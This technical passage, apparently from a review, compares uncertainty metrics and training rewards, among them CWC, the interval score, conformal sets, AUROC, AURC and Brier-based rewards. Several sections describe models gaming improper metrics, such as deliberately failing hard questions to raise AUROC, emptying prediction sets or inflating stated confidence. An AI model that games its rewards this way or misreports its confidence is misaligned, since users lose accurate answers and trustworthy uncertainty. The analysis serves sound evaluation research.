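Intervals of zero width score a perfect 0 because the penalty multiplies the width. They cover nothing, so the penalty factor is about 3 × 10¹⁹, but the product is still zero. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, found that networks occasionally produced this solution. Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training*, wrote that it happens frequently. With η at 50, gradually narrowing the intervals would make the score far worse before the width reached zero, so a network probably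 has to reach this solution in a sudden jump. The training method, simulated annealing, makes random jumps.

Intervals can meet the coverage target and still be useless. This fault is subtler than a network whose upper and lower limits coincide, which a developer would notice.

### A hedge with exactly 90% coverage

*Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm power generation forecasts* (Khosravi, Nahavandi and Creighton, 2013) used the networks to forecast the output of an Australian wind farm five to thirty minutes ahead. It compared the new method with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by retraining a model on resampled data, and concluded that the bootstrap was better for the shorter horizons and the new method for the longer ones.

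Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, objected that nobody could tell how good the intervals were, because the CWC is not proper. In their example, every outcome x is drawn from the density 12(x − ½)² between 0 and 1, so values near either end are the most likely. The honest 90% interval leaves out 5% of the probability on each side and runs from 0.017 to 0.983. Its CWC is its width, 0.966.

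A forecaster who wants a better score can ignore all of this and give the interval from 0 to 1 in 90% of cases, chosen at random, and the single point 0.5 in the rest. Coverage is 90% and the average width is 0.9, so the CWC is 0.9.

The example also leaves out that, on a test of 1,000 forecasts, this forecaster can be sure of meeting the 90% target by giving the full interval exactly 900 times. Honest intervals fall short of 90% on nearly half of such tests by chance alone, and their CWC more than doubles when they do.

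Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*, which analyzed how the criterion had affected their published results and discussed alternatives. Kabir and colleagues credit the reply with a new version that adds the penalty to the width instead of multiplying:

CWC = W + e^(η(1 − α − C)) if C < 1 − α,

and just W otherwise. Zero width now scores about 3 × 10¹⁹, the worst possible value instead of the best. But the random hedge never incurs the penalty, so it still scores 0.9 against 0.966 for honesty.

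### The interval score

Pinson and Tastu recommended a much older approach, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. If the interval runs from l to u and the outcome is y, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance by which y falls outside the interval),

where lower is better and the second term is zero if y is inside. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so missing by one unit costs as much as 20 units of width.

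To see which interval has the best expected score, suppose the forecaster raises the upper limit by a tiny amount ε. The width grows by ε. If the outcome lies above u, the miss shrinks by ε, which saves 2ε/α. The expected change is therefore

ε · [1 − (2/α) · P(y > u)].

This is negative when P(y > u) is greater than α/2 and positive when P(y > u) is smaller, so the best upper limit leaves a probability of exactly α/2 above it. By the same argument, the best lower limit leaves α/2 below it. For a 90% interval, these limits are the 5% and 95% quantiles, which the outcome falls below with those probabilities.

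Here are the expected scores in Pinson and Tastu's example, ignoring chance variation in coverage.

| Forecast | Coverage | Original CWC | Additive CWC | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 to 0.983 (honest) | 90% | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.983 |
| 0 to 1 in 90% of cases, otherwise the point 0.5 | 90% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1.650 |
| Always the point 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 7.500 |

The hedge does badly on the interval score because the outcome is on average 0.375 away from 0.5, which gives each single-point forecast an average penalty of 20 × 0.375 = 7.5. The score penalizes each miss separately, so extra coverage on one forecast can't offset a single-point forecast's miss on another.

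The interval score is proper only for those two quantiles. Two forecasters who give the same limits get the same score, even if one expects the outcome to be near the middle of the interval and the other expects it to be near the ends. With whole-number outcomes, different intervals can also have the same expected score. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) gives the example of a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For 80% intervals, "1 to 2" and "0 to 3" both have an expected score of 3, although the first covers 80% of outcomes and the second covers all of them.

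FluSight's weighted interval score covers more of the distribution. For a median m and K intervals at levels α₁, …, α_K, it is

(1/(K + ½)) · [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · (interval score at level αₖ)].

The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ, so a miss at any level adds only its distance from the interval. Each term is proper for its own quantiles, so the sum is proper for all of them together. With many levels, the sum constrains most of the distribution, but not how probability is spread beyond the outermost limits.

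People who use the CWC often want the shortest interval with 90% coverage, which need not leave equal probability on each side. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no score can reliably reward reporting it, at least for some broad and practically relevant classes of distributions. One of their examples, with α = 0.1, shows why. Under distribution A, 90% of the probability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the rest from 2 to 5, so the shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1. Under distribution B, the 90% is spread from 0 to 2, so the shortest interval is 0 to 2. Now take a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of A and gives B the remaining 0.1%. The interval from 0 to 1 now covers slightly less than 90%, and the shortest interval jumps to 0 to 2. But expected scores change only slightly when beliefs do, so any score that clearly favors "0 to 1" under A must still favor it here. (Whether such a score exists for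 mixtures of bell curves is an open question.)

### Where a network puts its misses

A wind power forecasting network trained on interval width and coverage can reduce width by failing to cover the hours that are hard to predict. This is a more natural strategy than deliberately leaving one forecast in ten empty at random, which nobody would sell to a wind farm.

Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt in calm hours, which are 90% of the total, and 10 megawatts in storms. The target is 80% coverage. Intervals that cover 80% of hours in both conditions are 2.6 megawatts wide in calm hours and 25.6 in storms, for an average of 4.9. If the network instead gives zero-width intervals in every storm and widens the calm ones to 3.2 megawatts, it covers 89% of calm hours and still 80% of all hours, but the average width falls to 2.9. The average falls because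 a megawatt of width adds more coverage in calm hours than in storms. Even at the edge of the widened calm intervals, an extra megawatt covers nearly three times as much probability as it would in the center of a storm interval. The interval score, for which lower is better, favors the original intervals, at 6.7 against 11.3.

Kabir and colleagues describe something similar in real networks. They write that when the cost function includes only coverage and width, the network minimizes it by keeping its intervals narrow during sudden rises and falls, when a power grid operator most needs the forecast, and missing by a large distance. They trained 500 networks per setting to predict British wind power five minutes ahead. The table compares training on the CWC with training on a cost that adds the interval score to the gap between actual and target coverage. All figures are percentages of the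 range of outcomes.

| Target coverage | Trained on | Average width | Average distance of a miss | Approximate interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | CWC | 3.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| 80% | Interval score and coverage gap | 5.1 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | CWC | 4.6 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| 90% | Interval score and coverage gap | 6.9 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 95% | CWC | 5.4 | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| 95% | Interval score and coverage gap | 7.7 | 0.4 | 8.5 |

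Average coverage was within half a percentage point of the target in every row. At 80%, the networks trained on the CWC had intervals about a third narrower, but their misses were more than ten times as large. The last column is a rough calculation from the reported averages. By that measure, the second method did better at 80% and 90% and the CWC did better at 95%, so the narrower intervals sometimes made up for the larger misses. The comparison also makes the CWC look better than it is, because it leaves out networks whose intervals made no sense, and training on the CWC failed more often.

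Pearce and colleagues proposed a different repair, which makes the penalty additive and averages the width over only the intervals that contain the outcome. This defeats Pinson and Tastu's hedge, because its zero-width intervals no longer count and its average width rises from 0.9 to 1. But in the storm example, a network can still reduce its average width by covering none of the storms, which gives 3.2 megawatts instead of the 4.9 that honest intervals average. On ten standard datasets, Pearce and colleagues' method gave intervals about 10% narrower than the leading alternative, with coverage closer to the target. Average width and coverage can't show how much of that gain came from better predictions and how much from moving the misses to harder cases.

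The CWC is still in use. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses the original multiplicative version as its primary metric. *Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis* (2026) uses a modified version to choose how smooth its fitted curves should be. Its penalty is milder, so a model slightly below the coverage target can be chosen if its intervals are much shorter. The danger there is small because ordinary smoothness settings are unlikely to produce empty intervals.

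In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets and named the CWC as one of the two most dependable, while noting that its minimum of 0 occurs at zero width. They tested whether the metrics rank the same models in similar ways, which, as with the influenza scores, gives little evidence of what happens when someone trains a model to optimize them.

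### Conformal prediction and the empty set

Classifiers and language models that answer multiple-choice questions can report a set of possible answers instead of an interval. Conformal prediction builds these sets to contain the right answer with a chosen probability on average, however bad the model is.

For a 90% coverage target, a developer might take 99 calibration questions with known answers and give each a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. The threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the prediction set contains every answer whose misfit score is at or below the threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, so the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

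A bad model meets the coverage guarantee by giving large sets, so developers usually compare methods by average set size. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, with one answer that is certainly right, and 10% are hard, with ten equally likely answers.

| Answers in the set | Overall coverage | Coverage on hard questions | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for easy questions, nine for hard ones | 99% | 90% | 1.8 |
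| One for easy questions, none for hard ones | 90% | 0% | 0.9 |
| One for every question | 91% | 10% | 1.0 |

The second strategy meets the target with half the average set size of the first by giving the user no information about the hard questions. As with the storms, each answer adds 1 to the size of a set and its own probability to the coverage, so including the most probable answers across all questions reaches 90% with the smallest average size. This leaves out the answers to hard questions, which are all improbable.

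The standard procedure can produce this result without anyone optimizing set size. If 92% of the questions in a large calibration set are easy, their misfit scores of 0 fill the lowest 92% of the ranking. The threshold is then 0, and every hard question gets an empty set.

A user who sees an empty set can at least tell that something is wrong. If a developer bans empty sets, the result is the third strategy, which gives a single answer to each hard question. That answer looks as certain as the answer to an easy question, but it is wrong 90% of the time.

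If set size becomes a training target, the model can also lower it by misreporting its probabilities. Suppose 85% of questions are easy and 15% have two equally likely answers. With accurate probabilities, the threshold is 0.5 and the sets for the hard questions contain both answers, so coverage is 100% and the average size is 1.15. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over ten answers on just under two thirds of the hard questions, the threshold stays at 0.5, the sets for those questions become empty, and the average size falls to about 0.95. Coverage is still just above 90%, so the guarantee holds and recalibrating on fresh questions doesn't help.

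The interval score's remedy doesn't work for sets of labels, since a wrong label usually has no distance from the right one. An evaluator can instead fix a penalty for each miss in advance and add it to the set size. If the penalty equals 20 extra answers, the best set includes every answer with a probability above 1/20, whatever happens on other questions. The hard questions then get all ten answers, for an average total of 1.9, compared with 2.9 if their sets are left empty. With a penalty of only 5, the empty set is best again. It is then an honest report that no answer is worth listing under that penalty, much like abstaining when the penalty for a wrong answer is known.

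### Guarantees for hard groups

A simple check is to compute coverage separately for intervals of different lengths, one of several tests of interval forecasts that Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) mention. In Pinson and Tastu's example, it exposes the hedge because the full intervals cover 100% of outcomes and the single points cover none. It also rules out empty prediction sets. But the strategy of giving one answer to every question passes, since all its sets are the same size and together they have 91% coverage. To catch that strategy, the evaluator needs another way to tell which questions are hard.

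Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three small language models on multiple-choice questions. Each model gave one answer if its uncertainty was below a threshold and abstained otherwise. After training, the researchers used a conformal method to set the threshold, aiming to keep errors to at most 10% of the answers given. When the mix of groups changed moderately between calibration and testing, using a single threshold for all questions led to error rates above the limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials.

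Salem and colleagues' remedy sets a separate threshold for each group, such as hard questions within a subject, and falls back on a broader group if the narrow one has too little data or its threshold rejects the question. The method divides the permitted chance of failure among all the groups, so the limits hold for all of them at once. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B had no violations in 500 trials. Without grouping by difficulty, the violation rate returned to 11%, the same as with a single threshold.

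As a result, the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Part of this drop is unavoidable because small groups provide little evidence. To be 98% confident that a group's error rate is below 10%, a developer needs at least 38 answers from that group with no errors. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, Qwen3-4B met the error limit for every group by abstaining on every question, which doesn't help anyone in those groups.

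These thresholds were fitted to finished models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models to meet the group limits. A model could then easily meet those limits by abstaining, unless the training also rewarded answers. Training could also change which questions count as hard, because Salem and colleagues allow a question's difficulty to be estimated from the model's own behavior.

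## AUROC and risk-coverage curves: metrics that see only the ranking

A model that abstains below a confidence threshold can decide well when to answer even if its confidence numbers are badly off, as long as its right answers rank above its wrong ones in confidence. Two popular metrics, AUROC and AURC, measure only this ranking. Until recently, researchers used them mainly to compare finished models, but two papers from 2026 use this kind of metric as a training reward.

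### Ten answers in order

Here are ten answers, sorted by a model's confidence in them. The last column is the error rate among all answers down to that row.

| Confidence | Result | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 0% |
| 0.86 | wrong | 25% |
| 0.80 | right | 20% |
| 0.74 | right | 17% |
| 0.65 | wrong | 29% |
| 0.52 | right | 25% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 33% |
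| 0.30 | wrong | 40% |

AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

AURC uses the last column. If the model answers only its most confident question, its coverage is 10% and its error rate is 0%. If it answers its four most confident, coverage is 40% and the error rate is 25%. Plotting error rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. AURC is its average height, here 0.19, and lower is better. With six right answers out of ten, a perfect ranking would score 0.11 and a random one 0.40 on average.

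A third metric, coverage at risk, is one point on the same curve. It is the largest share of questions the model can answer while keeping its error rate within a limit. With a limit of 20%, the model can answer its top six questions, so its coverage is 60%. Lowering the limit to 5% reduces coverage to 30%.

### Rescaled confidence gets the same score

These calculations use the confidence values only to sort the answers. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on some questions and a 30% chance on others. It could report 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.99 and 0.98, and all three metrics would be the same. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the expected Brier score rises from 0.23 for the honest reports to 0.53 for the inflated ones.

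Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* when they applied temperature scaling to an overconfident model answering medical exam questions. The fitted temperature compressed confidences between 0.5 and 1 into a range from about 0.50 to 0.62, but the risk-coverage curve did not change.

Honest confidences are still among the reports that maximize expected AUROC. Suppose two answers are independently right with probabilities p and q, where p > q. If the model ranks the first answer higher, the pair comes out in the correct order with probability p(1 − q) and in the wrong order with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, which is positive, so the model should rank the likelier answer higher. Honest confidences rank every pair this way, but so does any other set of numbers in the same order, so AUROC is proper here but never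 strictly proper.

It can even fail to be proper when results depend on each other. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, gives an example with four events:

- With probability 1/2, only events 1 and 2 happen.
- With probability 7/16, only event 3 happens.
- With probability 1/16, only event 4 happens.

The honest ranking puts events 1 and 2 first, and its expected AUROC is 31/48, or 0.65. Moving event 3 to the top raises this to 33/48, or 0.69. The move lowers AUROC by 1/2 if events 1 and 2 happen, but raises it by 2/3 if event 3 happens. The amounts differ because AUROC divides by the number of pairs, which depends on how many events happen.

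Byrne proves that the honest ranking is optimal if the results are independent, or if the forecaster knows in advance how many events will happen. In a second example, with 100 events and uncertainty about which of two statistical models is correct, reversing the honest ranking raises AUROC only from 0.496 to 0.504, so this exception probably matters little on most tests.

A forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast can get a perfect AUROC without any ability to predict. On a series of coin flips, they report a confidence in heads between the highest they have given before a tails and the lowest they have given before a heads. Every heads then has a higher confidence than every tails, so AUROC is exactly 1.

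### Failing the harder questions on purpose

A language model can also raise its AUROC by changing its answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 50 questions right and a 60% chance for each of another 50. If it answers them all and reports those chances, it should get 45 right in the first group and 30 in the second. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs. The right answer has the higher reported chance in 900 pairs, and the two are tied in 825. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is 0.70.

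Now suppose the model answers the second group wrongly on purpose and reports a confidence of 0 for each answer. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives 45 × 55 = 2,475 pairs, of which 2,250 are in the correct order and the rest are tied. AUROC rises to 0.95, while accuracy falls from 75% to 45%.

Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a flawed confidence reward that let it score higher by deliberately getting hard questions wrong. On the easiest questions in one dataset, the model had an accuracy of 20% and an AUROC of 0.94. The same model trained with a sound reward had an accuracy of 63% and an AUROC of 0.64. Neither reward used AUROC, but anyone using AUROC to choose between the two models would have picked the one with 20% accuracy.

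AURC resists this strategy because every error raises it. A wrong answer in place k of the ranking counts against the model at every coverage level from k answers upwards. With N answers, it adds

(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N) / N

to AURC. This form, which Luo and colleagues take from *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024), shows why failing on purpose can't help. A model that wants an answer at the bottom of the ranking can put it there and still try to get it right. AURC also avoids Byrne's exception, because an answer's weight depends only on its place in the ranking and not on how many other answers are right.

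Some researchers subtract the lowest AURC possible at the model's accuracy to try to isolate the quality of the ranking, but this "excess AURC" reintroduces the problem.

| | Tries every question | Fails the harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 45% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Coverage at 10% risk (higher is better) | 50% | 50% |

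Coverage at 10% risk is the same in both columns because the model would not have answered the harder half anyway. AURC also gives little reason to try the questions ranked lowest in confidence. On a test of 1,000 questions, getting the least confident answer wrong adds only one millionth to AURC.

### AURC's own flaws

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. In a list of ten answers ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 0.29 to AURC and an error in last place adds 0.01. A model can therefore improve in both accuracy and AUROC and still get a worse AURC.

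For example, suppose model A's answers, ranked from most to least confident, are three right, then five wrong, then two right. Model B's are one wrong, then three right, one wrong, three right and two wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| B | 60% | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The last column is Traub and colleagues' replacement, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. At each coverage level, it divides the number of accepted wrong answers by the number of all questions, where AURC divides by the number of accepted ones. An error in first place is then only ten times as costly as one in last place, compared with 29 times under AURC. On a large test with an overall error rate e,

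AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2,

so raising either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves it. Failing the harder half of the 100 questions would raise it from 0.09 to 0.16, which is worse. On a benchmark of 13 confidence measures and six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of the six.

Whether AURC's weighting is a fault depends on the use. If a hospital wants a model to handle only the 5% of cases the model is most confident about, an error on the top-ranked case is much worse than one in the middle of the ranking. AUGRC also ignores the confidence values themselves and uses only their ranking. Traub and colleagues intend this, and they criticize the Brier score because calibration affects it.

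### Training on the ranking

Luo and colleagues used AURC as a training reward. During training, the model writes 32 responses to each of 48 questions and states its confidence in each response. The method pools all 1,536 responses, sorts them by confidence and assigns each one α, the AURC weight for its place in the ranking. The reward is +α for a right answer and −α for a wrong one. Plain AURC would give right answers no reward, which the researchers feared would slow learning.

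They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Their version left out some of the necessary passages. They also trained Qwen on math problems. The table shows Qwen's results after HotpotQA training, averaged over two HotpotQA test sets. The second row shows results for the Brier-based reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

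| Reward | AURC | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 |

The ranking reward gave the best ranking, but its calibration error was nearly five times that of the Brier reward. Overall accuracy was about the same or slightly lower. The gain in AURC was smaller when the researchers sampled the models' answers at random and averaged five runs, with an AURC of 0.48 for the ranking reward and 0.51 for the Brier reward. After mathematics training, the values were 0.24 and 0.26.

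The reward also encourages overclaiming, which AURC itself does not. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of α(2p − 1). If p is above one half, this reward grows as the answer moves up the ranking, provided the other responses stay where they are. The pool's total reward is still highest when the likeliest answers come first, but the training method credits each response only with its own reward. An answer that is 60% likely to be right therefore earns a higher expected reward when its stated confidence places it above one that is 95% likely.

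Luo and colleagues then tried the HotpotQA-trained models on medical exam questions, looking for a confidence threshold at or above which at least 75% of answers were right. For the ranking-trained model, that threshold was a stated confidence of 1, and 78.9% of the answers it gave with that confidence on the test questions were right. The Brier-trained model met the target on the validation questions but fell to 72.2% on the test questions.

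The researchers take this as evidence of better control over errors, but it rests on very few answers. The ranking-trained model's threshold accepted 3.0% of 1,273 questions, so its 78.9% accuracy is 30 correct answers out of 38. The other model's 72.2% is 13 out of 18, and chance could easily explain the difference.

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares only responses to the same question and penalizes the model unless the better response has a higher confidence by at least a set margin. The paper argues that there is no reliable absolute target to train towards because nobody knows the true probability. But a proper score such as the Brier score can be used for training without knowing the true probability, because it only requires the outcomes.

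### Training for coverage at a chosen risk

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward around coverage at risk. They pool several hundred responses, sort them by confidence, and find the threshold τ that accepts the most responses within each of seven error limits, from 0% to 25%. For each threshold, a response with confidence c gets a reward of (c − τ)² if it is right and above τ or wrong and below it, and −(c − τ)² otherwise. With τ at 0.5, a right answer gets 0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and −0.04 at 0.3.

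The full reward also includes terms for correct answers, for the Brier score, and for using many different confidence values. The last term helps because language models tend to state round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, so many answers tie, and a threshold accepts or rejects tied answers together. On one mathematics test, a model trained only for correctness used four confidence values. At every threshold, at least a third of the accepted answers were wrong, so its coverage was zero at every error limit up to 30%.

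These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after mathematics training, averaged over three mathematics tests.

| Reward | Coverage at 5% risk | AURC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0% | 0.310 | 70.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.8% | 0.193 | 73.1% |
| Luo and colleagues' ranking reward | 0% | 0.217 | 72.7% |
| Coverage reward | 42.4% | 0.125 | 73.1% |

The jump from 0.8% to 42.4% comes partly from breaking ties. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed the coverage terms but kept the Brier term and the rewards for varied confidence, coverage was still 16.3%. The coverage terms added the rest, and accuracy did not fall. After training on HotpotQA, coverage at 5% risk on that dataset was 74.7%, compared with 34.7% for the Brier reward. Results were weaker for a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B. Its coverage on the mathematics tests was 0.7% at 5% risk and 37.7% at 10% risk.

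In this comparison, models trained with Luo and colleagues' reward ranked answers worse than models trained with the Brier reward, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues had found. Rodriguez and Rohrbach had adapted the reward to a different training setup, so their result doesn't refute the original, but the reward's advantage may depend on the details of the setup.

The coverage reward does not favor honest confidence reports either. For a fixed threshold, a confidence of 1 maximizes the expected reward whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. The Brier term, which has equal total weight, works against this. But with a single threshold at 0.5 and no reward for variety, the best report for an answer with a 70% chance of being right would still be 83%, and for an answer with a chance above 75% it would be 100%.

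The coverage terms can also reward deliberate errors, although coverage at risk itself never does. If τ is 0.9, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0.81 from the coverage term, while a right answer with a confidence of 1 gets 0.01. Rodriguez and Rohrbach limit this effect by weighting correctness five times as heavily as all the coverage terms combined. They warn that carelessly raising the coverage weight can teach the model to give terrible answers with zero confidence.

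### When a ranking is enough

Both papers defend their choice on practical grounds. If a system only has to answer the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person, the ranking determines which cases go where. The threshold can be chosen afterwards from labeled examples, and it doesn't matter whether it is 0.7 or 0.985.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele et al., 2026) shows how this can work with a guarantee. The paper's system identifies molecules from mass spectra and sets aside low-confidence identifications, for instance for an expert to handle. For each possible threshold, the method uses labeled examples to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. It then picks the threshold with the most coverage among those whose bound is within the user's limit. The true error rate stays within that limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, even if the confidence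 values can't be read as probabilities. Choosing a threshold just because it meets the limit on the labeled examples gives no such guarantee, as the Brier-trained model's result on the medical questions illustrates.

Users who want probabilities can often recover them too. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used 1,000 labeled mathematics problems or 500 HotpotQA questions to fit a two-parameter correction that preserves the order of the answers. After correction, the coverage-trained model had a better Brier score than the Brier-trained one on the mathematics tests (0.148 versus 0.166), but its ECE was still worse (0.125 versus 0.087).

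Both repairs require labeled questions of the same kind as those the system will face. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach applied the corrections to other subjects, the coverage-trained models had an ECE of 0.22 after mathematics training and 0.27 after HotpotQA training. The Brier-trained models had 0.26 and 0.27, so training on a proper score didn't solve this problem. A threshold chosen on one subject can fail on another for the same reason, and the system may then send too few doubtful cases to a person.

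The reported numbers also have to preserve the ranking. If a model rounds both 0.99 and 0.98 up to 1, no correction can separate those answers. Recalibration can't fix answers that a model learned to get wrong either, so the training reward has to protect accuracy, which AUROC alone would not do.

Someone who asks a chatbot a single question has no ranking to consult and usually no labeled examples. If the model gives its answer 98% confidence when the answer has a 30% chance of being right, they will probably believe the 98%.

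## When the reward is proper but training does not follow it

Under a strictly proper reward, the true probability is the best confidence to report, but training may not reach that optimum. Tan and colleagues trained models with several such rewards, and the results still tended to differ, with more overconfidence under the rewards that penalize it least. Training had stopped short of the optimum, and the shape of the reward influenced the direction of the remaining error.

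If training can adjust a confidence value continuously, the gradient of the Brier score moves it towards the honest value. But a language model writes its confidence as text, and reinforcement learning can only change how often it writes each value. The model learns which values to prefer by sampling them.

### Confidence values the model hardly ever tries

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined the confidence that models state before this training starts. They sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of each model's answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also had high confidence.

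A short calculation shows why this is hard to undo. Suppose the model writes the confidence cᵢ with probability πᵢ, and sets these probabilities through internal scores ηᵢ, with πᵢ proportional to e^(ηᵢ). This is the softmax function. If cᵢ has the expected reward uᵢ, the average reward is J = Σ πᵢuᵢ. Raising ηᵢ makes cᵢ more likely and takes probability from the other values in proportion, so

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

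The term in brackets is how much better cᵢ scores than the model's current average. The factor πᵢ makes the slope close to zero if the model almost never writes cᵢ. If one value has probability 1 − ε, the absolute values of all the slopes add up to at most 2ε.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and a model states a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of samples and 0.3 in the other 1%. The expected Brier loss is 0.57 for 0.9 and 0.21 for 0.3, so the honest value is much better. But the gradient toward 0.3 is only 0.0036, compared with 0.09 if the model stated both values equally often. With groups of eight samples, 92% of the groups don't include 0.3.

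The gradient still points in the right direction, so unlimited training would reach the reward's optimum, but Wang and colleagues trained for only 160 updates. Their argument also treats each score as a separate parameter. Training a real network to write 0.4 probably also makes it more likely to write 0.3, so the obstacle may be smaller than the formula suggests.

They tracked three training methods, including the Brier-based reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. During training, calibration error fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models gave fewer than 5.3 different confidence values, on average, across eight answers to the same question. The models had mostly shifted probability among a few common values, which can lower calibration error for the same reason that reporting the average does.

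The fall in AUROC appears in the training curves but mostly not in the final tests. On eight mathematics benchmarks, four of the five methods that Wang and colleagues tested ended with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.82, above the untrained model's 0.72. So a model can learn to rank its answers better even if it uses only a handful of confidence values.

Qwen3-8B adjusted its confidence less well to harder questions. After training with the Brier-based reward, its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. These gaps and the model's calibration errors on the two tests imply that its confidence was about 7 points too low on MATH-500 and about 22 points too high on MinervaMath.

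### Teaching the model to use the whole scale first

To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers from the untrained model for each of about 37,000 problems. They then replaced the confidence in each answer with a target halfway between the share of the 50 answers that were right and that answer's own score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2, so the average target over all 50 answers is 0.4.

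Because 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers then picked an equal number of examples for each confidence value. The model learned to write the target confidence after all of these answers, but learned to imitate the reasoning only from the correct ones.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, such as trivia and reading comprehension.

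| Training | Accuracy, math | ECE, math | AUROC, math | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Supervised stage only | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Brier-based reward only | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Both | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The supervised stage also improved the average ECE and AUROC of the other four methods. Across all five methods and 16 benchmarks, ECE fell in 61 of 80 cases.

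The supervised stage alone doesn't produce honest reports. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that Qwen3-8B solves about 94% of the time, it raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.31 because the model reported far too little confidence. This probably happened because the training set had equal numbers of examples for every confidence value, so the model saw as many low targets as high ones. Reinforcement learning with the Brier-based reward brought ECE back down to 0.03. The supervised stage seems to help mainly by getting the model to report a wider range of values, so that the proper reward can reinforce the more accurate ones.

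### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, can also turn a proper reward into an improper one. It samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Subtracting the mean is harmless, but Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence.

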